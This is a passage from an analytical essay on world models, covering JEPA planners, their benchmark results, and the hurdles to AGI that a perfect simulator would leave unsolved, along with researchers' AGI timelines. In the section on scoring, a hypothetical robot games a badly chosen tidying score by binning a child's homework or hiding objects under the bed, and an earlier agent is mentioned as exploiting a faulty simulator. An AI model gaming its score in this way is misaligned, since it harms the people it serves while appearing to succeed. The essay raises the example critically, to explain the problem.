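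In other worlds, the most predictable feature can be a distorted version of the variable. For a joint that wanders at random between two hard stops, that feature is a cosine of the joint's position, which squeezes together the positions near the stops. Klindt and colleagues prove that within their class of worlds, only Gaussian variables guarantee an undistorted feature.

They tested this on images of a simulated two-jointed arm. With joint angles drawn from a Gaussian distribution, a linear formula linking angles and latent states accounted for up to 95% of the variation. With images from an agent trying to reach targets, it never accounted for more than half. In the best case, a linear formula could still recover about 80% of the variation in each angle, so much of the information remained. But the distances were distorted, and straight lines in the latent state corresponded to indirect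 paths for the arm. The agent's data broke several assumptions at once, so the test doesn't show which one mattered most.

The practical advice is to collect data through nearly random exploration, which also worked best for the Manhattan taxi networks. Random movement is easy for a simulated arm, but it rarely completes a task such as filling a kettle.

Another theorem in the paper shows that planning in the recovered latent state is as good as planning in the true variables, if the function that scores plans doesn't change under rotation. Distance to a complete goal state meets this condition. A score based only on where a cup ends up, ignoring the lighting, does not, because it singles out one variable. The theorem also assumes the planner already has a model of what each action does. LeJEPA has no actions and no predictor, and Klindt and colleagues say that the effects of actions must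 still be learned.

### Defeated by a change of colour

The same research group built LeWorldModel, a small planner that adds actions and a predictor to LeJEPA's method. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other planners on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into a given position. Under standard conditions, LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of trials, and DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder trained on a large and varied set of photographs, succeeded in 92%.

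The researchers then changed one property of the scene at a time. The starting rates in this test were already much lower than in the standard test. PLDM in the table is another JEPA planner.

| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
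| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

A new shape changes how the block moves, so some loss of performance is understandable. But LeWorldModel also failed in 94% of trials with a new background, which has no effect on the block's motion. Its latent state evidently still depended on colour. Nothing in its training could have removed that dependence, because encoding a colour that never varies doesn't increase prediction error. Kang and colleagues' video models likewise relied on colour more than on speed.

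DINO-WM's performance fell very little when the pusher or the block changed colour, although it was already low. Its encoder and that of V-JEPA 2, which worked in two unfamiliar laboratories, had been trained on far more varied data than the small models trained on one task. The table is therefore a reason for caution about those small models, but it doesn't show how a large JEPA would cope with a repainted kitchen.

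### Good predictions, bad plans

Developers usually choose between versions of a model by their one-step prediction error because it is easy to measure, but this can favour the wrong model. Suppose a robot has to push a cup onto a mark. It touches the cup in only ten of its 1,000 recorded steps, and the cup moves ten centimetres each time. Model A predicts the arm perfectly but predicts that the cup never moves, so its average squared error is (10 × 10²) / 1,000 = 1. Model B predicts every push correctly but puts the arm two centimetres off at every step, so its average squared error is 4. Model A has the lower error, even though it can't predict the effect of a push.

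Model A predicts four times better by this measure, but it is useless for planning the push because it predicts that the cup will stay where it is whatever the robot does. No plan therefore looks better than any other. With Model B, the robot can plan the push and use the next camera image to correct the model's errors about the arm.

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, examined how closely prediction accuracy is related to planning success. They trained LeWorldModel for up to five more passes through its data in each of three simulated environments, then measured its prediction error and its success at planning. To express the error in physical terms, they trained a separate network to estimate object positions from the latent states.

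On Push-T, the first extra pass cut the error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94.4%. The next four passes cut the error by a further 11% but raised success only to 94.7%. Across the 15 versions saved from the end of the first pass onwards, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. In a task that involved moving between two rooms, the error fell by 93% and success fell by 0.7 percentage points, a difference well within the noise.

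The test scores were very noisy. In a third task, picking up and placing a cube, the same unmodified model scored from 58% to 84% depending on the test's random seed. Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation can't detect effects smaller than about four to seven points, so they can't rule out a weak relationship. They also compared versions of one small model that already predicted well, so their result is a reason not to rank good models by prediction error, but it doesn't suggest that a planner can do without accurate predictions.

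Maes and colleagues found much the same using a different approach. Prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even when the scene looked very different from the training data.

These findings are compatible with a theorem in which prediction error does limit planning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, define regret as the chance of reaching the goal that a planner loses by following its model's best plan instead of the truly best one. For a plan of T steps in a world without randomness, they prove that

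average regret ≤ 2cT√R

Here R is the model's training error for the action it handles worst, and c depends on the environment. A small enough R guarantees good plans, and longer plans need a smaller R. But the formula gives only an upper bound on how bad the plans can be. If a planner already does much better than the bound, lowering it may not improve the plans. Developers also usually look at the average error across actions instead of R, and the average hides Model A's large error on pushing.

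Model A has a close counterpart among real networks. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pushing task with several small objects. LeWorldModel solved 98% of trials on Push-T but only three of 1,200 on the new task. The researchers could not recover the positions of the pusher or the objects from its latent state. Random actions changed only 0.37% of the picture per step, compared with 0.64% on Push-T, so an encoder lost very little by ignoring everything that moved. The Gaussian requirement kept the latent states spread out, but it doesn't specify which differences between images they should preserve.

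The fix was to add a small network during training that predicts the action from two successive latent states, which is impossible if the encoder drops the pusher. Success rose from 0.3% to 35%, but most of the gain came from scenes where the pusher only had to reach a zone itself, which it did 99% of the time. When it had to steer an object sideways into place, it succeeded in 16% of trials. A hand-written program with access to the true positions always succeeded at this, so the task was feasible and the failures came from the learned planner.

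### What abstraction saves and what it loses

Pascale Fung, who founded AMI Labs with LeCun and others, argued for JEPA at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. According to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, she contrasted generative models, which must produce every pixel, with JEPA, which is meant to model causes correctly. The article reports that JEPA models are smaller, faster and much more robust to noise and changes in the surroundings.

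The speed of V-JEPA 2-AC supports the first two claims. The claim that the design is robust in general is harder to accept, because LeWorldModel failed when its background changed colour. The study that reported this failure, which LeCun co-authored, concludes that current world models remain brittle. Fung also has a company to promote, though Google's researchers arguably have a similar interest in promoting Genie.

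Cui and colleagues make a more careful theoretical argument for abstraction. A latent state with few numbers may not represent everything the future depends on, but one with many needs more data to learn reliably. They treat predicting the full input as the extreme case, which leaves nothing out but needs the most data. The best size lies in between and depends on how much data there is. Their theory therefore favours abstraction when robot recordings are scarce, and the advantage should shrink as recordings accumulate.

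An encoder trained before the task is specified may discard details that the task requires. A crack in a cup hardly affects where the cup will be a second from now, but it matters a great deal to someone about to pour in boiling water. A generative model is penalised for leaving out a visible crack, but the penalty may be small because the crack covers few pixels and a pixel loss favours whatever fills the frame. Neither method learns which details are important unless its training includes actions, rewards or goals that depend on them.

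Generated video has other uses that latent predictions can't easily match. A person can watch it and spot errors, such as a gripper passing through a cup. GPT-4o could judge it in *World-Gymnast*, and ordinary robot policies can practise on it directly because they expect camera images. Latent predictions need a specially trained decoder before anyone can inspect them, and the decoder may add details that weren't in the prediction.

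The two approaches are also more similar than the dispute suggests. Dreamer 4, GameNGen and Cosmos all predict compressed states, which they can then turn back into pictures. JEPA predicts compressed states too, but nothing forces them to contain enough information for a picture. This is an advantage for quick control of a robot arm but mostly an inconvenience for training and checking other systems, so a robot could reasonably use one model of each kind.

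### From finger movements to a week's project

A planner that looks only one step ahead fails at tasks as simple as moving a cup from the left of a table to the right. The goal picture shows both the cup and the hand on the right. Moving the empty hand right immediately makes the scene look more like the goal picture, while reaching left for the cup makes the two look less alike. A planner that always reduces the difference between the scene and the goal picture will therefore move the hand right without picking up the cup.

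Planning further ahead avoids this trap, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly, reaching 10¹⁸ with ten possible movements at each of 18 steps. People deal with this by planning at several levels. In Fung's example, a robot told to clean a room has to divide the job into smaller tasks, then divide those into motor movements.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) does this with two levels. A learned encoder summarises a chunk of movements in a few numbers, and a slow model predicts the chunk's result. The planner first searches for a few chunks that lead to the goal. The slow model's predicted latent state after the first chunk then becomes the target for a fast model, which finds the individual movements. Both levels replan as new images arrive.

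Given only a picture of the final goal, V-JEPA 2-AC alone failed every pick-and-place trial on a real Franka arm. With the second level, it succeeded in 70% of trials with a cup and 60% with a box. These rates are close to the 80% and 65% in Assran and colleagues' tests, where people supplied the intermediate pictures, so the second level largely replaced that help. On Push-T, the second level helped more as the goal got further away, raising success from 84% to 89% for goals 25 steps away and from 17% to 61% for goals 75 steps away.

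Both levels in that system use the same kind of latent state. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gave each level its own kind, so that the upper levels could discard details that matter only briefly. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, the upper levels kept the robot's position but not the pose of its legs. The success rate was 18% with one level, 73% with three and 63% with four. A three-level version with one shared kind of latent state did only about half as well as the full system, so discarding the leg pose helped.

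The upper levels discarded such details only where some parts of the scene changed much faster than others. This did not happen in the pushing and lifting tasks, and adding a third level made planning much worse on Push-T. Zhang and colleagues think the recordings were too short, since each training example for a higher level must cover more time. The method also improved plans in tests on recordings of real robots, but no robot carried out those plans.

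This is still far from the way people plan a working week. At four movements a second, a 40-hour week contains 576,000 steps. If each level covered 16 steps of the one below, so that the first level above quarter-second movements predicted four seconds at a time, five extra levels would be enough. Training data is a bigger obstacle than the number of levels, because a level that predicts whole weeks gets only one example from each recorded week, or about 50 a year, while the lowest level gets 576,000 from the same week. The robot recordings that trained V-JEPA 2-AC lasted a few seconds each.

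A week-long project also has no single picture that can serve as its goal. A scene in which "the report is finished and the client is satisfied" could look like almost any office. Words state such goals better, and they can describe the steps as well. Strohm and colleagues trained a small network to turn sentences into target latent states. On the medium and hard pushing tasks, their repaired planner succeeded in 4% of trials when given one sentence for the whole push, and in 25% when given a sentence for each stage. A language model could write such sentences for a longer job, much as Gemini wrote captions for Genie 4.

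## Which hurdles would remain if the simulator were perfect?

Premise 5 is that no other hurdle is as large as the lack of a world model. To test it, suppose an agent has an exact simulator of any physical situation. The agent describes a starting situation and a series of actions, and the simulator returns what would follow, with the right probabilities where chance plays a part. Each run uses no resources and damages nothing.

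The perfect simulator needs some limits, or it would provide the answers too. It is limited to a billion runs a second, and it doesn't reveal the laws it uses. The agent also has to supply the starting situation, so it still has to find out, for example, whether a steel cup is full.

### Go and computer code already have exact simulators

The rules of Go are an exact simulator of a small world, because they give the next position for every legal move. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules by playing against itself, and beat the best programs of the time at all three. But each game needed its own training run, and each resulting network could play only the game it was trained on.

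Besides a simulator, AlphaZero had a goal, winning, and a rule that scored every finished game. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis calls this one of the great things about games, because the result shows whether a strategy was good. The physical box has no such rule, which weakens a possible defense of premise 5, that a simulator of everything would produce an expert in everything.

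Computer code also has an exact simulator, since a computer can run it. This helps a great deal in training, because a laboratory can have a model write thousands of programs and reward those that pass a set of tests. But somebody has to decide what to test. For example, running a hospital's appointment program will show whether it gives two patients the same slot, but not whether the sickest patient should come before the one who has waited longest.

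Even a perfect world model contains no information about which goal an agent should pursue. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, explains that a world model mathematically separates how the environment behaves from what the agent is trying to achieve. This separation also lets an agent change its goal while keeping its model.

### An exact model does not make planning cheap

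Search means finding a good series of actions among all the possible ones, which can be hard even with a perfect model. For example, a simulator that can try a billion codes a second would need at most ten seconds to find the ten-digit code to a keypad lock, but it could need 32 trillion years to find a 30-digit code.

Stephen Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes a related difficulty called computational irreducibility. Even if we know a system's rules, we may have to follow them step by step to work out its behaviour. A perfect simulator would remove this difficulty by carrying out the steps without using any of our computing time. But planning works backward from a desired result to the actions that produce it, which can be hard even when running forward is easy. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but if they are large enough, no known method for ordinary computers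 can recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

Hassabis puts the number of possible Go positions at about 10¹⁷⁰, too many for any program to examine. AlphaZero learned to estimate which moves were promising and who was winning. With 250 legal moves a turn, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ ways to play the next six moves. If a program uses learned estimates to keep only the best three moves each turn, 729 remain. The rules of Go don't include these estimates, but a program can learn them by playing unlimited practice games.

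A perfect simulator would allow the same for physical tasks, so search should become much easier for any task with a reliable score. That is a good reason not to count search as a separate hurdle. Hassabis also argues that natural systems have a structure that networks can learn, because processes such as evolution and weathering shaped them. He contrasts them with problems such as factoring, which may have no pattern to learn. AGI only has to match people, and people can't guess a 30-digit code either.

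### Scoring results when no rule can do it

Many tasks have no reliable score. Suppose a robot has to tidy a bedroom and is scored on the number of objects it removes from the floor. A perfect simulator would correctly predict that sweeping everything into the bin, including a child's homework, earns full marks. If the programmer forbids the bin, the robot can push everything under the bed. These plans would work in a real bedroom, whereas the agent that avoided fireballs by exploiting a faulty simulator would have failed in the real game. The fault is in the score, and a better simulator helps the robot find more ways to exploit it.

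An AI judge could replace the simple count, as GPT-4o did for the robots that practised in generated video. But even a good judge becomes unreliable when success is rare. Suppose it accepts every success and 1% of failures. If half of all attempts succeed, 99% of those it accepts are real successes. If only one in 1,000 succeeds, that share falls to 9%. A judge that works well for easy tasks may be nearly useless for a task that no system can yet do.

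The difficulty may be smaller than these examples suggest. Language models have learned a lot about what people want, and one given a description of the bedroom will probably flag the missing homework. A parent could also watch the simulated result and reject the plan before the robot moves. Such checks may be enough for everyday tasks, but they work less well when the result takes years to judge or when the judges can't say what they are looking for.

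Hassabis proposes one such task, inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. An agent could play millions of rounds of any candidate game and measure whether the first player always wins or how long beginners keep improving, but people would have to judge the game's elegance. In the same 2025 interview, Hassabis said that current systems couldn't narrow such a vague request down to something they could work on. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improves programs step by step, was good at precise targets such as faster matrix multiplication. His remark describes an older generation of systems.

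### Learning that lasts

Continual learning is lasting improvement from new experience after training, without losing earlier skills. Suppose a client tells an office assistant on Monday that each department needs its own invoice. The assistant should prepare separate invoices on Thursday without a reminder, and after a few months it should be better at handling clients in general. A perfect simulator can't supply the first ability, remembering the instruction, because it calculates what could happen and has no record of what the client said.

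A language model can keep the instruction in its context (the text it receives with each request) or in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Adding to the context is quick and leaves the weights unchanged. But a context of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, so a worker who reads, hears and writes 50,000 words a day would fill it in 15 working days. Saving notes elsewhere and retrieving them when needed avoids this limit, provided the system finds the right note.

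Changing a model's weights can alter how it handles every later case, including cases that no note covers. This matters most for skills. A person can learn to drive from fifty hours of lessons, but not from reading a transcript of those lessons before each journey.

However, changing the weights can destroy older skills. Take a tiny network that computes

answer = w₁a + w₂b

and starts with both weights at 1. On an old task, a and b are both 1 and the right answer is 2, which the network gives. On a new task, a is 1, b is 0 and the right answer is 3. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, so the network now answers 4 on the old task. Weights of 3 and −1 would be right for both, but the network has to practise both tasks to find them.

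To help a network keep old skills while it learns new ones, engineers can mix old examples into the new training, penalise changes to the weights that matter most for the old ones, or freeze the network and train a small addition to it. The robots that improved in *WorldSample* did so through lasting changes to their weights. But the reported results cover only the tasks the robots practised, so they don't show whether other skills survived.

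A perfect physics simulator would make physical skills easy to rehearse, since the agent could recreate any old situation. It would also remove one reason for learning continually, because an exact model of physics never needs revising. Chu and colleagues distinguish models that predict one step, models that simulate many steps, and models that revise themselves when their predictions keep failing. An assistant would still need the third kind to model its employer's software and rules.

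In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far current systems fall short of AGI, which they define as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten abilities, worth ten points each, based on a standard psychological theory of human intelligence.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
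| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storage is the ability to learn and keep new information, such as a person's preferences, a procedure or the plot of a film. It was GPT-5's largest gap, accounting for ten of the 43 missing points. Visual processing and reasoning, which a physical simulator seems most likely to improve, together accounted for nine. But the framework deliberately leaves out motor skills, so it would understate the value of simulators for an AGI that had to do housework.

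The total also depends heavily on the decision to add up the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine of the ten points for speed while being unable to retain anything between sessions, and doubts that such a system could count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) considers averages in which strength in one ability can't make up for the absence of another. One of these, the geometric mean, multiplies the scores, so GPT-5's zero for storage makes its overall score zero. If storage rose to four points out of ten, the geometric mean would be 56%, while the ordinary total would rise only from 57% to 61%. Whether memory is a hurdle "of comparable size" therefore depends partly on whether other abilities can compensate for its absence.

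These scores are at least a year old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether newer models still score zero. In April 2026, Hassabis still named continual learning and memory among the problems that researchers had yet to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

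Recent systems give some support to the view that notes are enough. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on better memory software, not on any change to its weights. Reynolds calls long contexts and retrieval a way to fake persistence, but an employer may not care where the assistant keeps the client's instruction. The objection is stronger for skills, because solving a game with notes doesn't show that a system can improve at a profession over several years as a person does.

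### Choosing goals and asking new questions

An agent with a perfect simulator would still have to decide what to simulate. Oh lists autonomous goal formation among the unsolved problems he considers critical for AGI. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, compares the ideal scientific AI to a B student who notices what everyone else missed. He wants tests of whether such systems can challenge what they learned in training and ask non-obvious questions that open new lines of research.

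People can supply the goals for most jobs, and an accountant who never asks an original question is still intelligent. Whether asking original questions is a hurdle therefore depends on what AGI means. In January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the highest creativity of scientists and artists. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as saying that proposing a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude the combined abilities of all educated people from their definition. It doesn't require an AI to do what Einstein did, because hardly any well-educated adult could.

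Hassabis's test for this kind of creativity is to give a system only the knowledge available before Einstein's discoveries and see whether it can make them itself. In the podcast, he proposed a cut-off of 1900 and asked for both special relativity (1905) and general relativity (1915). Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* instead quotes him proposing a cut-off of 1911 and asking only for general relativity.

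The later date makes the test easier because a system with the 1911 cut-off could read Einstein's idea, published in 1907, that acceleration mimics gravity. Someone in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space sees dropped objects fall to the floor, just as they would on Earth. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that Einstein had this idea in 1907 and called it his happiest thought. The system would still have to discover that gravity is a curvature of space and time, which Einstein began to work out in 1912.

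Running the test is also difficult. A model has to be trained only on old text, because modern text contains the answer. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) shows that such training is possible with a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. That date is too late for this test, since both theories were already well known by then, and an earlier cut-off leaves less text to train on. A model might then fail because it had too little training data, not because it was unable to form new theories. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) avoids the shortage by rewriting known discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms, but a model trained on modern text might still recognise them.

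Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks the missing ability is abduction, which means inventing an explanation for something surprising. He accepts that language models can find patterns in data and derive consequences from assumptions, and says they could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. But he considers them "structurally incapable" of inventing those assumptions. He argues that patterns in data could not have led Einstein to them, because Newton's theory fitted almost everything. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet.

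Evidence since January has weakened the case for the word "structurally". Zahavy says that the ARC puzzles, in which a player infers a hidden rule from a few examples, test the leap to the most plausible explanation. ARC-AGI-3, a later ARC benchmark, requires the same leap. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1% for both models, and Astra scored far higher only months later. Zahavy could still reply that the puzzles don't test the physical imagination that Einstein used.

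His remedy is an interactive simulator like Genie. An agent needs to be able to intervene in a scene, for example by cutting the lift's cable, instead of only watching a video of it. If he is right, better simulators would also help with inventing new theories, and premise 5 would be easier to defend.

A perfect simulator would help, because it would supply the evidence that Einstein lacked. An agent that accepted Newton's theory of gravity could simulate Mercury's orbit for a century and find that it differed from the theory's prediction by 43 seconds of arc, about a hundredth of a degree. The agent could even find questions automatically, by searching for situations in which its theory and the simulator disagree. However, it would still have to decide which disagreements matter, because even a slight error in its theory of splashing water would produce a new disagreement at every puddle.

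A learned simulator would be much less useful for Einstein's thought experiment about light in a lift. If a lift three metres wide accelerates through space as fast as objects fall on Earth, its floor catches up with a beam of light crossing it by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton. Einstein concluded that gravity must bend light in the same way. No ordinary video could show an effect this small, so a simulator trained on video would probably show light travelling straight in a lift at rest on Earth. An agent that trusted the simulator would then wrongly reject the theory that gravity bends light.

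### Whether prediction amounts to understanding

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) argues that even a complete model of how states change would not amount to human understanding. One of its examples is a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, in which a network of dominoes that spring back up after falling works as a computer. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. One stretch of dominoes falls if the network finds a divisor, and a different stretch falls if the number is prime.

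Suppose someone asks why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never fell. The box can correctly show that neither its neighbours nor their neighbours fell, but the explanation people want is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi say that no amount of tracking dominoes will reveal the concept of a prime number.

They consider the reply that "641 is prime" could itself be a state in the model. They answer that if a state can contain any abstract idea, no failure could count against the theory that understanding consists of having a world model. The theory would then claim only that a system understands if its states already contain the understanding.

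Researchers can test whether a model contains an abstract state, so this answer is too quick. Somebody who knows about primes can divide 641 by the nine primes up to 23, find a remainder each time, and predict the domino computer's result without simulating the dominoes. The same prediction works for a computer made of water pipes. A system that treated the two machines as unrelated would fail this test, so the claim that it represents primality can be refuted. Beckmann and colleagues ran a similar test by editing a taxi network's internal map and checking whether its next turn changed as predicted.

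The argument is therefore convincing against a simulator like the box, which tracks only physical objects, but weaker against an agent that learns its own abstract model from the box's output. The remaining hurdle is finding the right abstractions, which is similar to Zahavy's problem of finding new theories.

### Predicting people and institutions

The office assistant also has to predict whether the manager will agree to a proposal, and perhaps how a ministry will respond to a new tax scheme. Chu and colleagues treat social life as a separate world, governed by beliefs, goals and norms. People are physical, so an exact physical simulator could predict them in principle. But the assistant would need the starting state of the manager's brain, which nobody can measure. Small errors in that state might also matter. Hassabis mentions chaotic systems, whose outcomes depend heavily on initial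 conditions, as possible exceptions to what learned models can predict.

People also react to predictions about them. Suppose the share of a town that goes to the beach is

share = 0.8 − 0.6 × forecast

because people avoid crowds. A public forecast of 80% would bring only 32% of them, while a forecast of 50% would be correct. But if everyone stays at home when the forecast is above 50%, and everyone goes otherwise, every public forecast will be wrong. The forecaster could know each person's mind perfectly and still have no correct number to publish.

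AGI needs to predict people only as well as other people do, and people do this without simulating neurons. Language models may have an advantage, because people write more about their motives than about how hard they push things. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ability to infer what others believe as part of on-the-spot reasoning, in which GPT-5 scored seven points and GPT-4 none. That score also covers planning and logic, and short tests of this kind are far easier than predicting what a ministry will do. Still, with more data and experience, a language-based system may learn to predict people well enough, even if nobody builds a better physical simulator.

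### How the hurdles sort

| Hurdle | Effect of a perfect physical simulator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a good plan | Eased | Allows unlimited practice, if the task has a reliable score |
| Keeping old physical skills | Eased | The agent can rehearse them at any time |
| Remembering what happened | Unchanged | The simulator has no record of real events |
| Scoring success | Mostly unchanged | People can inspect results early, but still have to say what they want |
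| Choosing goals | Unchanged | No prediction shows which goal is worth pursuing |
| Predicting people and institutions | Mostly unchanged | Nobody can measure the starting state, and people react to forecasts |
| Inventing new theories | In dispute | It supplies evidence, but perhaps not the explanation |
| Understanding | In dispute | Depends on whether abstract states count as part of a world model |

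Premise 5 therefore looks false as it stands. An office assistant that never touches a physical object still has to remember events and decide what counts as success, and a perfect simulator supplies neither ability. A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. It says that simulators deal with physical skill, while language models and better memory deal with most of the other hurdles. Simulators would then be one of several lines of work that have to succeed, and the slowest would determine when AGI arrives.

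## How researchers judge the remaining hurdles and the time they will take

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on which hurdles the forecaster thinks remain and how soon each might be overcome. Researchers who give dates rarely explain this reasoning, but most have said what they think present systems lack, and this shows which premises they accept.

### Where seven researchers disagree

Their disagreements start with premise 2, that language-based systems lack an adequate world model.

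| Researcher | Do language models lack an adequate world model? | What would supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Yes | A model that predicts latent states |
| Fei-Fei Li, founder of World Labs, now at AMD | Yes, of space | A model that generates and simulates 3D scenes |
| Eric Xing, university president in Abu Dhabi | Yes, for practical skills | A simulator such as PAN 2 |
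| Richard Sutton, pioneer of reinforcement learning | Yes | The agent's own experience |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Yes | Explicit symbols and rules |
| Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind | Yes, if they learn only from text | Video and simulated worlds |
| Trenton Bricken, researcher at Anthropic | Not for office work | More data on each kind of job |

In her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and points out that even models trained on images do little better than chance at estimating distances and sizes or mentally rotating objects. Her company, World Labs, proposes a model that works with text, images, video and 3D data together. *Atlas* (2026) introduces its latest one, which can generate a minute of video along a camera path the user chooses and can reconstruct a real room from a few photographs. These abilities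 mostly concern how a place looks from another viewpoint. They address Li's complaint about distances well, but a robot also needs to predict what will happen when it pushes something.

Xing compares learning from text to learning to swim from a book. According to WAM, he says written knowledge is valuable but not enough for practical skill. That claim is the narrow version of premise 2, and the success of language models at puzzle games doesn't affect it. WAM also reports that he calls PAN 2 only a first step towards physical intelligence.

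In September 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models have no model of the world themselves and imitate people who do, so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. GPT-6 Astra has since written programs that predicted what would happen in unfamiliar games and checked the predictions against the screen. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim as he stated it.

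Such results do less to challenge the rest of his position. Sutton's ideal agent has a policy, an estimate of how well things are going, a way of perceiving its situation, and a transition model, and it keeps improving all four from the results of its own actions. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which he wrote with David Silver, likewise describes agents that learn over years from a continuous stream of experience. A simulator that learns from other people's videos and then stops learning would not meet this standard, however realistic it looked. Sutton therefore treats the lack of a world model and of continual learning as parts of the same problem, while most other researchers list them separately.

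In May 2025 Bricken told Patel that even if progress in AI methods stopped, people should expect white-collar work to be automated within about five years, because the work is so valuable and data on each kind of task is fairly easy to collect. His forecast requires neither a simulator nor a new way of learning. He allowed that the models might still lack general intelligence. Someone who defines AGI by economic effect might still call the result AGI. By the definition used here, a system that needs new data collected for every job lacks the ability to learn a job, which is arguably the main requirement.

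Transformer goes further than Bricken and suggests that language models might reach AGI before any alternative is ready, given enough data and large enough networks. It argues that scaling still works and that there is little hard evidence it will stop. The same article quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". If he is right, trends in computing power are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because overcoming at least one hurdle will take a new idea.

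LeCun shares that view and adds a reason why the idea may be slow to arrive. According to Alliancy, he said at Sciences Po in September 2026 that the big American and Chinese companies are all competing on the performance of language models, and that none can turn to something else for fear of falling behind. That is too sweeping, since Google DeepMind has worked on Genie for years. But Genie generates pictures, and LeCun's complaint does seem to hold for the abstract prediction he prefers.

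### Four years nearer in nine months

Hassabis has given more dates than the others, and they have moved quickly.

| When he spoke | What he expected | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| Shortly after Google's May 2026 conference | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |

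Between January and October, the middle of his range moved more than four years closer, from mid-2033 to early 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he says in the October interview, which Mint carried.

Better simulators don't appear to be the main reason for his confidence. Tom's Guide attributes part of it to progress with autonomous agents, which use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. In May he had described current agents as essentially a practice run for AGI. He also admitted, according to Tom's Guide, that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, so his dates may not be purely a forecast.

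Hassabis's definition of AGI may also have changed. In January, in remarks that Marcus transcribes, he added physical intelligence to it, mentioning elite athletes and saying that robotics was still "way off" that level. Mint's account of his October definition mentions only the full cognitive range of the human brain. If he no longer requires an athlete's body control, some of the four years came from an easier goal. That requirement would also be the part of the goal for which learned simulators matter most.

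Hassabis does not think a simulator would be enough for AGI. In April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems still to be solved. If these were the only hurdles and were independent of each other, he would have to give each an average chance of about 79% of being solved within three years to think AGI more likely than not in that time, since 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about 0.5. With a fourth hurdle, the figure would be 84%. These are high probabilities for research problems without an agreed solution, but they would be reasonable if he thinks that more scale or better software will solve most of them. The gains from better memory software on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence for that view.

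Marcus expects no AGI this decade, for the reasons Hassabis gave in January: current systems are nowhere near inventing a new theory of physics or a new kind of art, and robots are far behind human bodies. A better simulator could at most remove the second reason. In a June 2025 essay, Marcus had also criticised language models for failing to form robust models of the world, but he wants those models to be made of explicit symbols that a program can inspect and update. Genie's frames contain no such symbols, so he can accept premise 2 and still reject premise 3.

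LeCun and Hassabis disagree about language models, but their timelines are compatible. According to Alliancy, LeCun thinks an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge eventually, but not in the next three years. That would put it no earlier than September 2029, while Hassabis's range runs to about October of that year. LeCun was also talking about a system better than people, which could come some time after AGI.

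### What larger groups of researchers expect

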